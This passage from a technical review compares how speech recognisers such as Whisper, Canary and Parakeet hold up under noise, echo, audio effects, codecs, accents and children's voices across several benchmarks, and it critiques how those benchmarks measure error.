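Accuracy on clean speech predicted robustness poorly. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model made less than half as many errors as the large Whisper model on clean audiobooks, but environmental noise degraded it more than four times as much. Models that handled noise well could still do badly with echo. Parakeet had the best white-noise score in the table, but its room score was well over twice Whisper's. The gap was similar on TED talks, where Whisper had a room score of 4.0 and Canary, another Nvidia recogniser, had 11.7.

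In the first version, from 2024, HuBERT and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model both beat the large Whisper model on RIRs, but in the later results they do about five times worse than Whisper. Shah and colleagues changed both the severity levels and the score between versions, and either change could have contributed. The 2024 score divided a model's whole WER by DeepSpeech's, so Whisper's higher error rate on clean speech made its score worse. The later score subtracts the clean WER before dividing.

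The 2024 version also tested how much the results depended on the particular noise sample. Shah and colleagues computed the WER of the whole test set at 10 dB for each of 30 draws of white noise, then calculated the variance across the draws. They did the same with the environmental recordings. Most models varied more with white noise, which is surprising because samples of white noise are much more alike than environmental recordings are. This is possibly because white noise did more damage at 10 dB and left more words that a model could easily get either right or wrong. The tiny English-only Whisper model had the second-lowest variance with environmental noise and the second-highest with white noise. HuBERT's variance was low with both.

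Individual transcripts may have varied much more than the low variance here suggests, because each WER pools a whole test set, and lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out. With 2,620 utterances and independent draws, the pooled WER would fluctuate only about a fiftieth as much as the error rate of a typical single utterance. Somebody who repeats one command in a noisy kitchen could therefore get much less consistent results.

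Shah and colleagues (2024) also found that noise and echo affected female and male speakers differently. They divided the WER for women by the WER for men. For most English models, this ratio was slightly above one on clean speech, moved closer to one in noise, and moved further from one with simulated room echo. The narrowing in noise may partly result from adding similar numbers of errors to both groups. If men start at 4% and women at 5%, and noise adds 20 points to both, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.04 although the gap is still one point. The widening under echo is stronger evidence of a difference between the groups, because adding equal errors to both would have lowered the ratio.

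### Newer tests of echo

Mild echo can do as much harm as fairly strong noise. In *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, the assistant's recogniser had a WER on LibriSpeech of 5.7% without added noise, 7.2% at an SNR of 20 dB, 9.3% at 10 dB and 10.6% at 5 dB. Light echo, with an RT60 of 0.35 seconds, gave 10.0%. Nearly all the errors in noise were substitutions, which a user may find harder to spot than missing words. The noise conditions covered different numbers of utterances, from 672 to 1,319, so the smaller differences between them are less certain than the overall trend.

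Goswami found a smaller effect with the small Whisper model. RIR-Mega-Speech combines LibriSpeech with about 5,000 simulated RIRs, and Goswami compared 1,500 utterances with and without echo. Echo raised WER from 5.2% to 7.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points. WER was about 6% in rooms with an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. It was close to the clean level when the DRR was above 10 dB, and highest when long echoes were combined with weak direct sound. In the hardest recordings, Whisper confused similar consonants and dropped short words such as "the" and "to".

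Goswami then added white noise at 10 to 15 dB to 500 of the echoing recordings, which raised WER from 8.0% to 31.0%. This increase is far larger than the one from noise in *REMORA*, though the recognisers differ and the noises may too. Goswami didn't test the white noise without echo, so it's unclear from this experiment whether noise and echo together raise WER by more than the sum of their separate effects.

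A second benchmark, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), compares five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 pairs of clean and echoing recordings. The reported rise in WER from echo shrinks steadily with model size, from 15.5 percentage points for the smallest model to 2.3 for the largest. However, the WERs themselves are implausibly high. On clean audiobooks, the reported WER is 29% for the largest model and 36% for the small model, compared with 5.2% for the small model in RIR-Mega-Speech. Every reported WER also matches a whole multiple of 1/1,600 after rounding. The figures therefore look like the share of utterances with at least one error, which is a much stricter measure than WER.

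The character error rates in the same benchmark look normal. Echo added 3.8 points for the smallest model, 0.5 for the medium one and 1.4 for the largest, so the evidence that bigger models cope better with echo is good up to medium size and mixed beyond it. Goswami calls these RIRs real and measured, while RIR-Mega-Speech describes the same collection as simulated. Simulation leaves out some features of real rooms, including sound bending around furniture, uneven wall materials and anything that changes during the recording.

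WildASR tests echo and distance separately. Tay and colleagues used the image-source method to simulate rooms with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. For their far-field test, they kept the room's RT60 fixed and placed the microphone 4, 8 and 16 metres from the speaker. On English sentences read aloud, echo raised the average WER of seven recognisers by 5.3 points and distance by 11.7. Most of the increase came from one recogniser.

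| System | Clean WER (%) | With echo | At a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Whisper large v3 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Without Nova 2, a commercial recogniser from Deepgram, the average increases fall to 2.1 points for echo and 2.8 for distance. Most of these systems, released between 2023 and 2025, handled a simulated room well when the speech was read aloud in English. Echo raised errors more in conversation, adding 12.0 points to the average WER for English, and 25.5 and 27.0 points to the character error rates for Japanese and Korean.

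Averaging over utterances can hide high error rates, just as averaging over systems can. When Tay and colleagues increased the echo step by step for Qwen2-Audio, overall WER rose gradually, but WER at the 90th percentile of utterances rose faster. A minority of users would have received unusable transcripts even though many would have noticed little change.

### Several disturbances at once

In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) applied a wider range of conditions to one set of recordings. At the bank NatWest, they recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. They kept 2,919 clean utterances, altered them digitally, and ran them through several recognisers, including versions they had trained further on British speech.

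| Condition | Average WER (%) | How Haq and colleagues made it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | unmodified |
| Reverb | 9.8 | RIRs with an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds |
| Noise | 11.8 | noise, music or babble at 20 to −5 dB |
| Telephony | 12.9 | narrowband codecs |
| Overlap | 20.0 | competing speakers at 20 to 5 dB |
| Environment | 28.6 | combined device and codec effects, with quieter speech |

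Competing speakers did far more harm than noise, even though the strongest competing speech was 5 dB below the main speech and the strongest noise was 5 dB above it. This fits the idea that a recogniser can ignore a hum more easily than words. The extra errors didn't always matter to the task. One version of Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 49.8% with the strongest competing speech, but a language model reading its transcripts still chose exactly the right action for 67% of the questions. Most of the errors were filler words, and the important financial terms were often transcribed correctly.

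The "environment" condition shows how quickly errors accumulate when several faults occur together, as they often do in practice. It doesn't show which fault caused the errors, so a developer who got a poor score would need to test each part separately to know what to fix. The name is a little misleading, because the condition simulates devices and codecs more than surroundings.

### Recorded meetings and dinner parties

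Shah and colleagues also tested recognisers on real meetings from the AMI dataset and real dinner parties from the CHiME-6 dataset. Both include recordings from microphones worn by the speakers and from others elsewhere in the room. The figures below show how much higher each model's WER was than on clean speech. The paper's results table labels them as normalised, but they appear to be plain percentage points, because the text quotes another number from that part of the table as an ordinary WERD.

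| Model | Meetings, worn microphone | Meetings, room microphone | Dinner parties, worn microphone | Dinner parties, room microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 15.9 | 29.3 | 21.6 | 48.6 |
| Whisper small | 17.0 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 59.2 |
| Canary | 13.9 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 55.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.0 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 55.9 |
| HuBERT large | 27.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 82.1 |

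These results are far worse than those from simulated rooms. In Goswami's test, echo added 2.5 points to the WER of the small Whisper model, and even the rooms with the longest echoes added about 5. Meetings recorded across a room added 31.4 points, and dinner parties added 59.2. The WER of SpeechT5, an older model, rose by 527.7 points at the dinner parties, which means it inserted more than four words for every word spoken.

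People at dinner interrupt each other and talk at the same time. If the correct transcript covers one speaker and the recogniser also transcribes a neighbour, each of the neighbour's words counts as an insertion, even if it is transcribed correctly. A test that convolves one audiobook reader with an RIR can't produce this kind of error, so the comparison doesn't show that the simulations underestimate echo by a factor of ten.

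Casual speech also has false starts, half-finished words and fillers. If someone says "I um I think we should" and the recogniser writes "I think we should", a reader might prefer the shorter version, but against a word-for-word transcript it has two deletions in six words, a WER of 33%. Shah and colleagues don't mention removing fillers before scoring, so some of the gap between audiobooks and dinner parties could come from omissions like these. The sentences and speakers also differ from those in LibriSpeech. A tester can't match simulated rooms exactly to the real ones either, because neither collection lists the RT60 or DRR of each utterance.

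Comparing the two microphones within a gathering avoids several of these problems, since the people, words and manner of speaking are the same. For the large Whisper model, moving from the worn microphone to the one in the room added 13.4 points in meetings and 27.0 at dinner parties. Those increases reflect distance, echo, background noise and other speakers being relatively louder. The 15.9 and 21.6 points that remain with a worn microphone have more to do with how people talk in company, though that microphone also picks up some room sound and nearby speakers. By this rough division, room acoustics and noise account for at most about half of Whisper's extra errors in meetings and somewhat more than half at dinner parties.

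## Controlled tests with digital audio effects

Recordings often pass through software before they reach a recogniser. A phone network compresses them, a video editor speeds them up, and a microphone level set too high cuts off the loud parts. Shah and colleagues test fifteen digital effects, of which four are audio processing (resampling, gain and two filters) and eleven are special effects. Tay and colleagues test telephone codecs, clipping and inserted gaps. Both benchmarks keep the original transcript as the correct answer, which is fair only if a listener could still make out the words.

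### Filters, resampling and gain

A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a chosen cut-off, and a high-pass filter removes frequencies below it. Listeners identify vowels mainly by two resonances of the mouth and throat, which lie between roughly 300 and 2,500 Hz. Much of the hiss in "s" and "f" is above that range. A low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz therefore makes those two consonants harder to tell apart, while a high-pass filter at 3,000 Hz keeps the hiss and removes most of each vowel.

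Resampling to a lower rate has the same effect as a low-pass filter, because a recording holds no frequencies above half its sampling rate. Reducing the rate from the usual 16,000 samples a second to 2,000 lowers the limit to 1,000 Hz. Converting the file back to the original rate doesn't restore the lost frequencies.

Gain multiplies every sample by the same number. This doesn't distort the speech unless a sample exceeds the largest value the format can hold. The volume tool that Shah and colleagues used cuts off, or clips, anything larger, which flattens the peaks of the wave and adds frequencies that weren't in the speech. On the 16-bit scale, tenfold gain clips every sample above about 3,280, and fortyfold gain every sample above about 820. Speech with a typical amplitude of 3,000 would be clipped most of the time at fortyfold gain, so the test largely measures how well a recognizer handles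 clipping.

### Speed, tempo and pitch

Changing the speed by a factor s turns a recording x(t) into x(s × t). When s is above 1, the recording gets shorter and every frequency rises by the same factor, as when a record is played too fast. Changing the tempo alters only the length, and changing the pitch alters only the frequencies. The table shows what doubling the speed, tempo or pitch does to ten seconds of speech from a man whose voice has a pitch of 120 Hz.

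| Doubled | Length | Pitch of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 seconds | 240 Hz |
| Tempo | 5 seconds | 120 Hz |
| Pitch | 10 seconds | 240 Hz |

To raise the tempo, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping segments (30 milliseconds in Speech Robust Bench), moves them closer together and blends them where the waveforms match. To raise the pitch by an octave, it can move the segments farther apart to double the recording's length, then double the playback speed.

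Double speed is therefore double tempo plus a rise of one octave. It also loses everything above 4,000 Hz in the original, because those frequencies move above 8,000 Hz, the limit for a file with 16,000 samples a second. An average word lasts 125 milliseconds instead of 250, so the recogniser has about half as many frames to identify it from.

### Chorus, phaser and tremolo

A chorus effect adds delayed copies of the voice, so one person sounds like several speaking almost in unison. Shah and colleagues add two copies, at 40% and 30% strength, and vary the delays slightly over time.

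A phaser also adds a delayed copy, but the delay is only a few milliseconds, too short to hear as a repeat. The copy weakens some frequencies and strengthens others. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, the copy of a 167 Hz wave lags by half a cycle and partly cancels the original, while the copy of a 333 Hz wave lags by a full cycle and strengthens it. The delay changes continuously, so the weakened frequencies move up and down.

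Tremolo makes the volume rise and fall, here 20 times a second. At a depth of 100%, the sound fades to silence every 50 milliseconds, or about five times in an average word.

| Effect in Speech Robust Bench | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, highest frequency left | 6,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| Low-pass filter | 4,000 Hz | 2,833 Hz | 1,666 Hz | 500 Hz |
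| High-pass filter | 500 Hz | 1,333 Hz | 2,166 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
| Gain | 10× | 20× | 30× | 40× |
| Faster speed or tempo | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| Slower speed or tempo | 0.875× | 0.75× | 0.625× | 0.5× |
| Pitch up or down | ¼ octave | ½ octave | ¾ octave | 1 octave |
| Bass boost | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB | 50 dB |
| Treble boost | 10 dB | 23 dB | 36 dB | 50 dB |
| Chorus delay | 30 ms | 50 ms | 70 ms | 90 ms |
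| Phaser strength | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tremolo depth | 50% | 66% | 83% | 100% |

Three rows contain corrections to the published settings. Shah and colleagues give all the filter cut-offs in kilohertz, but every one except the 4 kHz setting must be in hertz. LibriSpeech audio has no frequencies above 8 kHz, so at the published cut-off of 500 kHz, a low-pass filter would change nothing and a high-pass filter would leave silence. Shah and colleagues also give the phaser's strength in seconds, but SoX, the audio program they used, treats that number as a proportion.

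### Telephone codecs

Tay and colleagues reduce each recording to 8,000 samples a second, pass it through one of two codecs and convert it back to 16,000. G.711 stores each sample as one of 256 values. Evenly spaced values would be too coarse for quiet sounds, so the codec first applies a logarithmic curve. For a sample x between −1 and 1, the version that Tay and colleagues used computes

F(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255 × |x|) / ln(256)

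and rounds the result. A sample at 1% of full volume lands at 23% of the scale, so quiet sounds get much finer steps than loud ones.

GSM, used in early digital mobile phones, uses about a fifth as many bits as G.711 and loses more detail. That is too few bits to store every sample separately, so the phone sends a compact description of how the speaker's vocal tract shapes the sound, and the receiving phone rebuilds the speech from that.

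### Results in Speech Robust Bench

The scores below are normalised WER degradations on LibriSpeech, averaged over the effects and severity levels in each category. Lower is better.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Audio processing | Special effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Canary | 1.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| HuBERT large | 2.1 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Whisper large | 3.9 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
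| Whisper medium | 3.9 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Whisper small | 4.3 | 27.9 | 4.5 |
| Whisper base | 5.9 | 63.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1 | 37.9 | 32.0 |

Canary made fewer than half as many errors as the large Whisper model on clean speech, but special effects degraded its performance about eight times as much as Whisper's. Shah and colleagues found that Canary was particularly weak on changes of speed and pitch, which Whisper handled well. The gap also appeared outside English audiobooks. Canary scored 10.6 on TED talks, 16.0 on Spanish and 13.0 on French, while Whisper scored 2.3, 4.0 and 5.6.

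If Whisper can transcribe a sped-up sentence correctly, the recording must still contain enough information to identify the words, so Canary's errors on it result from limitations in Canary. But when every recogniser fails, the recording may have lost that information, or the recognisers may share a weakness.

Whisper's advantage mostly disappears with filters, resampling and gain, where the medium model did nearly three times as badly as the large one. The base model did worse than the much older DeepSpeech, even though its WER on clean speech was less than half of DeepSpeech's. Small encoder-decoders may produce long stretches of wrong text when they get little usable sound, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

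In the 2024 comparison of women and men, effects that raised the pitch or removed high frequencies tended to increase errors more for women, while the opposite changes tended to increase them more for men. Women's voices are higher on average, so raising them by an octave probably takes them further from the training data.

A change of speed can do more harm when the speech is spontaneous. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded researchers discussing papers on language technology and tested three recognisers on the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed.

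| Recogniser | Australian, normal | Australian, 1.5× | Indian, normal | Indian, 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI's online service) | 18.2 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 17.1 |

These are WERs in per cent. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper built for word-for-word transcripts, went from clearly the best to no better than the others. Its low WER at normal speed calls for some caution, because Jin and colleagues used CrisperWhisper to draft the reference transcripts before people corrected them. Any mistakes the editors missed would count as correct at that speed. Each accent also had only one speaker, so the results can't separate accent from individual habits.

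### Codecs, clipping and noise gaps in WildASR

Tay and colleagues clip each recording relative to its own volume, flattening the highest 40% of amplitude values and then restoring the overall loudness. A quiet recording therefore gets as much clipping as a loud one, unlike in the gain test in Speech Robust Bench.

For the noise-gap test, they inserted three or five bursts of steady synthetic noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech. This added 0.6 to 2 seconds of noise without covering any words. They ran every test on conversations and on sentences read aloud. The table shows the average English WER of seven recognisers.

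| Condition | Conversation (%) | Read aloud (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| G.711 codec | 20.5 | 10.4 |
| GSM codec | 22.9 | 5.2 |
| Clipping | 30.6 | 15.6 |
| Noise gaps | 87.6 | 6.7 |

Two of the figures for read speech are mostly due to one recogniser each. G.711 raised the WER of Qwen2-Audio from 5.8% to 48.3%, but raised that of the other six systems by only 0.3 points on average. GSM, the lower-quality codec, raised Qwen2-Audio's WER by just 3.0 points, so missing high frequencies alone don't explain its errors with G.711. Most of these systems can handle a telephone codec on clearly read English. Clipping raised the WER of Nova 2 from 6.0% to 60.4%, and that of the other six systems by an average of 4.4 points.

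Noise gaps did far more harm to conversation than to read speech, so they are at best a partial explanation for the errors, and the recordings matter too. In Japanese and Korean, the character error rate rose from about 20% to about 140% on conversation, but by only 5.0 and 6.8 points on read speech. An error rate of 140% requires a lot of inserted text.

Part of the difference could come from the length of the recordings, because every recording gets three or five gaps regardless of length. If a recogniser inserts one wrong word at each of three gaps, the WER rises by 15 points for a twenty-word sentence and by 75 points for a four-word reply. Conversations contain many short replies, and one of the English examples that Tay and colleagues print is just "ah yeah". Conversations also differ in pauses, fillers and recording quality, and the recognisers made nearly five times as many errors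 on them even without added noise.

A tester could separate these causes by having people read out transcripts of the conversations, then inserting the same gaps at the same places in both versions. Replacing the noise with silence of equal length would show whether the sound or the interruption causes the damage. Without such controls, the rise of 67.7 points on conversation can't be used to predict how much the gaps would harm recognition of other speech. The GSM results have a similar pattern in Korean, where the codec added 28.0 points on conversation and 2.0 on read speech.

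### Whether listeners still understand the words

In March 2024, Shah and colleagues called digital effects "semantically irrelevant", which is reasonable for a small change of speed or a mild filter but doubtful at the hardest levels. A 500 Hz low-pass filter nearly eliminates "s" and "f" and removes the higher of the two main vowel resonances. "See" and "Sue" differ mostly in that resonance, so they sound much alike after filtering. The rest of the sentence is just as muffled, so it gives a listener less help in guessing the word. Raising the pitch by an octave also shifts the vowel resonances, far more than singing higher would, and can make one vowel resemble another.

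Listening tests give better evidence about tempo. In *Effects of Various Extents of High-Frequency Hearing Loss on Speech Recognition*, word scores fell in every group, including people with normal hearing, as experimenters shortened speech to 0.6 of its length. That is about 1.7 times normal speed, still slower than the hardest level in Speech Robust Bench. Noise lowered the scores further. In *Model-Guided Design of Low-Context Speech Probes for Cochlear Synaptopathy* (2026), 40% time compression in fluctuating noise reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 42.3% in a group with hearing difficulties. Compression also slowed responses by 232 milliseconds in noise, but not significantly in quiet. Listeners may therefore miss words in noise because of an effect they can ignore in quiet.

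Kawamura (2025), in *AI-Guided Learning*, compared listeners with a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser on LibriSpeech recordings played at 0.25 to 2 times normal speed. Above normal speed, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99, so people and the recogniser got worse together, though not necessarily by the same amount. On slowed speech, people's performance fell far less than the recogniser's. Errors on slowed recordings are therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the model than errors on fast ones.

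Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, found that when speech was sped up or slowed down, the error curves of several kinds of neural network had the same general shape as people's. People can cope with speech up to three or four times faster or slower than normal, with a steeper decline for fast speech. Adolfi and colleagues took the human curves from earlier experiments, so they compared the shapes of the curves, not scores on the same sentences.

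The networks differed sharply from people when silence was added to fast speech. In one version of this test, Adolfi and colleagues cut speech into 250-millisecond pieces, compressed each piece to 83 milliseconds, a third of its length, and added 167 milliseconds of silence to restore the original pace. The pauses help people recover words they miss in continuous fast speech, but none of the networks recovered in the same way. The noise gaps in WildASR also interrupt the speech but leave the words intact, so they may expose a related weakness, although the recognisers tested there are newer and the speech isn't compressed.

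Other comparisons also give mixed results. Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran standard hearing experiments on several recognisers and found that all of them used some features of sound differently from people, including the voice's regular vibration. More accurate recent systems tended to be closer to people. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that current systems can match or beat human listeners in background noise. A system that matches people in noise may not match them on tremolo or slowed speech, so each effect needs its own test.

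Time-compressed speech is also a poor substitute for naturally fast speech. *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates* (2019) notes earlier findings that people understand naturally fast speech less well than normal speech compressed to the same rate. People blur and drop sounds when they speak quickly, while a tempo effect shortens sounds that the speaker pronounced carefully.

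### What to measure before blaming the model

A benchmark needs people's transcripts of the same altered recordings, at every severity level, before it can treat an error as the model's fault. It also needs their transcripts of the unaltered recordings, because listeners make mistakes on those too. The model's excess degradation is then

excess = (model's WER altered − model's WER clean) − (listeners' WER altered − listeners' WER clean)

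Suppose a 500 Hz filter raises a recogniser's WER from 4% to 44% and listeners' from 4% to 34%. The recogniser's increase of 40 points is only 10 points larger than the listeners'.

The average can still mislead, because the recogniser may miss words that people hear and catch others that they don't. Scoring word by word avoids this. If nine out of ten listeners hear "Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "today", testers can count the error against the recogniser with some confidence, but the same error is weak evidence of a fault if only one listener hears "Tuesday".

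The listening task also affects what a test can show. The 2019 time-compression experiment had 20 native speakers type what they understood, with eight different sentences for each of 16 conditions. Using new sentences stops people from remembering the answer. Typing is the closest match to what a recogniser does, so the transcripts show whether people and machines perform equally well. But somebody who can't type out a muffled sentence may still recognise it among several options, so a multiple-choice test can show whether people still understand any of it. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) raises this concern about attack audio that people supposedly hear as meaningless noise, and argues for more sensitive tests of what they understand.

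Both sets of transcripts also need the same text processing, because WER depends heavily on it, as de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) point out in *Too Good to Be True*.

Testing every effect at four levels with enough listeners would be expensive. A method borrowed from hearing tests would be cheaper. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, compared Whisper with people by finding the signal-to-noise ratio at which each recognised half the words. The same method could find the filter cut-off or playback speed at which each loses half the words. For environmental sounds such as barking dogs, *From sound to source* already tests people on clipping, filters and time compression at several strengths, so models can be compared with them on each effect.

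WildASR comes closest to this for speech, with a 4.7% error rate for human annotators on a sample of the whole benchmark. But Tay and colleagues don't break that figure down by perturbation, and people could have done much worse on clipped recordings without raising the average by much.

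## Accents and voices, synthesised and recorded

Testers can change the speaker by synthesising the same words in another voice or accent, or by recording other people. Synthesis is inexpensive and keeps the sentences identical, but the result may lack features of real speech that recordings have. In recordings, however, the new speakers usually say different things into different microphones, so a rise in the word error rate can have several causes.

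### Three kinds of synthesis

Voice conversion extracts the sequence of speech sounds from a recording, combines it with a numerical description of another person's voice, and generates new audio. The new audio usually keeps the original speaker's timing and most of their accent. Accent conversion changes the pronunciation, and often the rhythm, but is meant to keep the speaker's voice. Text-to-speech generates speech from a written transcript, so it doesn't need a recording of the sentence.

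| Method | Starts from | Changes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | a recording | the voice | words, timing, most of the accent |
| Accent conversion | a recording | pronunciation, often rhythm | words, voice |
| Text-to-speech | a transcript | voice, accent, timing, intonation, background sound | words |

The March 2024 version of Speech Robust Bench has a test called "voice conversion" that actually uses text-to-speech. For each LibriSpeech transcript, Shah and colleagues picked a random speaker from VCTK, a collection of recordings in 12 accents, and used a program called YourTTS to read the transcript in that person's voice. YourTTS can also do voice conversion, which may explain the name. The test therefore compares two separate readings of a sentence, and a recogniser's errors could come from the new voice, the new intonation or flaws in the synthesis.

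Text-to-speech can also get words wrong. If it mispronounces a name, a recogniser that transcribes the audio exactly will be marked wrong. It can also copy the sound of a Scottish woman's voice but give her American vowels, which makes the result a poor measure of how well the recogniser handles Scottish accents. Somebody would need to listen to the output to rule out either problem.

### Accented volunteers against audiobooks

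For the recorded accents in the later version of the benchmark, Shah and colleagues dropped any Common Voice recording that scored below 3.4 on DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings of recording quality on a five-point scale. About a quarter of the speakers have South Asian accents, and another quarter have British accents.

The table gives scores for synthesised speech and recorded accents, and lower scores are better. Shah and colleagues label all of them as normalised WER degradations, but the accent scores may be in plain percentage points, as those for meetings and dinner parties appear to be. So it's safest to compare models within a column.

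| Model | Clean WER (%) | Synthesised audiobooks | Synthesised TED talks | Recorded accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.6 | 3.0 | – | 3.8 |
| Canary | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| HuBERT large | 2.1 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 25.4 |
| Whisper large | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Whisper tiny | 8.2 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 93.4 |

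Whisper scored ten times better on synthesised TED talks than on synthesised audiobooks, although YourTTS produced both. The difference in baselines probably explains this. Whisper already had a WER of 12.0% on the real talks, where speakers hesitate and restart. Synthesised speech has no such hesitations or restarts, though it adds difficulties of its own.

The accent scores have a bigger problem, because their baseline is LibriSpeech. Roughly,

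accent score ≈ effect of different text + effect of different recordings + effect of the accent

and the test can't separate the three terms. HuBERT and the base wav2vec 2.0 model learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech audiobooks, so any other recording would be unfamiliar to them, even one by an American. Their high scores may have as much to do with leaving audiobooks as with accents. A fairer baseline would be American speakers from Common Voice, with the same quality filter.

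Canary scored 205.0 on accented Spanish, compared with 2.0 for the large Whisper model, but accents are almost certainly not the cause. Canary had a WER of only 3.2% on Spanish audiobooks, and a score as high as 205.0 requires a great deal of inserted text, which suggests a breakdown or a wrong setting.

*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) also takes its baseline from a different dataset. Four open recognisers had WERs of 38% to 55% on recordings of 57 people in Nepal, against published figures of 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech. Dahal and Dahal say this comparison describes two datasets and does not measure the effect of the accent. Volunteers recorded themselves on their own devices, and some prompts contained specialist vocabulary. Each session also ended with a spontaneous answer, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference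 transcript, so a recogniser could be marked wrong there for disagreeing with Gemini.

### Real children and synthetic ones

Tay and colleagues tested whether synthesised speech can stand in for real speakers. They had a text-to-speech system, Qwen3-TTS, read transcripts of real children's English speech in children's voices. Whisper large v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech.

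The words were the same, so vocabulary can't explain the 18-point gap. Tay and colleagues listened to the synthetic versions and found that the pitch was roughly right but the hesitations and unsteady articulation were missing. Some of the gap may also come from the recordings, since real children move about and speak into ordinary microphones, while a synthesiser's output is clean. A developer who tested only on the synthetic voices would have expected about a sixth of the actual errors. The comparison covers one synthesiser and one group of speakers, and adults reading aloud might be easier to imitate.

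Children were by far the hardest English-speaking group across the seven recognisers in WildASR. The table shows average WER for English and average character error rate for Chinese, with unaltered read sentences for comparison.

| Speakers | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered read sentences | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Accents | 4.3 | 44.1 |
| Children | 25.4 | 49.8 |
| Older adults | 1.3 | 39.5 |

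Accented English was barely harder to recognise than the comparison sentences, and older English speakers' speech was easier. This doesn't show that age improves recognition, because the English set of older speakers has only 300 recordings, counts speakers as older from age 50, and may have had easy sentences.

The high error rates on Chinese speech also depend on more than the speakers. The accents are regional varieties of Mandarin, and the children are aged three to five. Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5% on the accents, while the other six systems ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. Tay and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2-Audio's training on more varied Chinese. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten wordings of the transcription instruction. Across these wordings, its error rate on Chinese children had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 points for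 any of the English groups.

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected ten hours of English speech by children and ten by older adults from YouTube. Whisper large v3 had a WER of 21.2% on the children, almost the same as in WildASR, and 16.7% on the older adults, compared with 0.2% in WildASR. Children were therefore hard to transcribe in two independent collections, but the results for older adults depended heavily on the recordings used.

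### From the 2020 audit to fourteen accents

Concern about unequal error rates grew after Koenecke and colleagues (2020) published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was substantial in all five systems. To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases that speakers from both groups happened to say. The gap was just as large on these phrases, so they attributed it to how the systems handled pronunciation rather than to unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar.

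Those products are now six years old. More recently, in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 156 people in fourteen accent groups acting out calls between customers and agents. All twelve open recognisers they tested made more errors on speakers of African American Vernacular English than on speakers of general American English, with average WERs of 10.1% and 7.1%. The ratio between the groups is 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the 2020 audit, but the audit used interviews rather than role-play, so the two ratios don't measure progress.

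| Accent | Average WER (%) | Accent | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | South African | 11.9 |
| General American | 7.1 | Welsh | 12.1 |
| Southern American | 8.8 | Mexican | 12.2 |
| Irish | 9.4 | Indian | 13.9 |
| Canadian | 9.9 | Scottish | 14.1 |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1 | Chinese | 14.6 |
| British | 11.7 | Singaporean | 14.8 |

The design controls for more factors than the accent test in Speech Robust Bench. All speakers used the same calling platform, did the same kind of task and drew on the same list of topics. But they improvised, so the words differ. Transcribers also kept local expressions such as the particles in Singapore English, so a recogniser's leaving out a "lah" counts as a deletion error.

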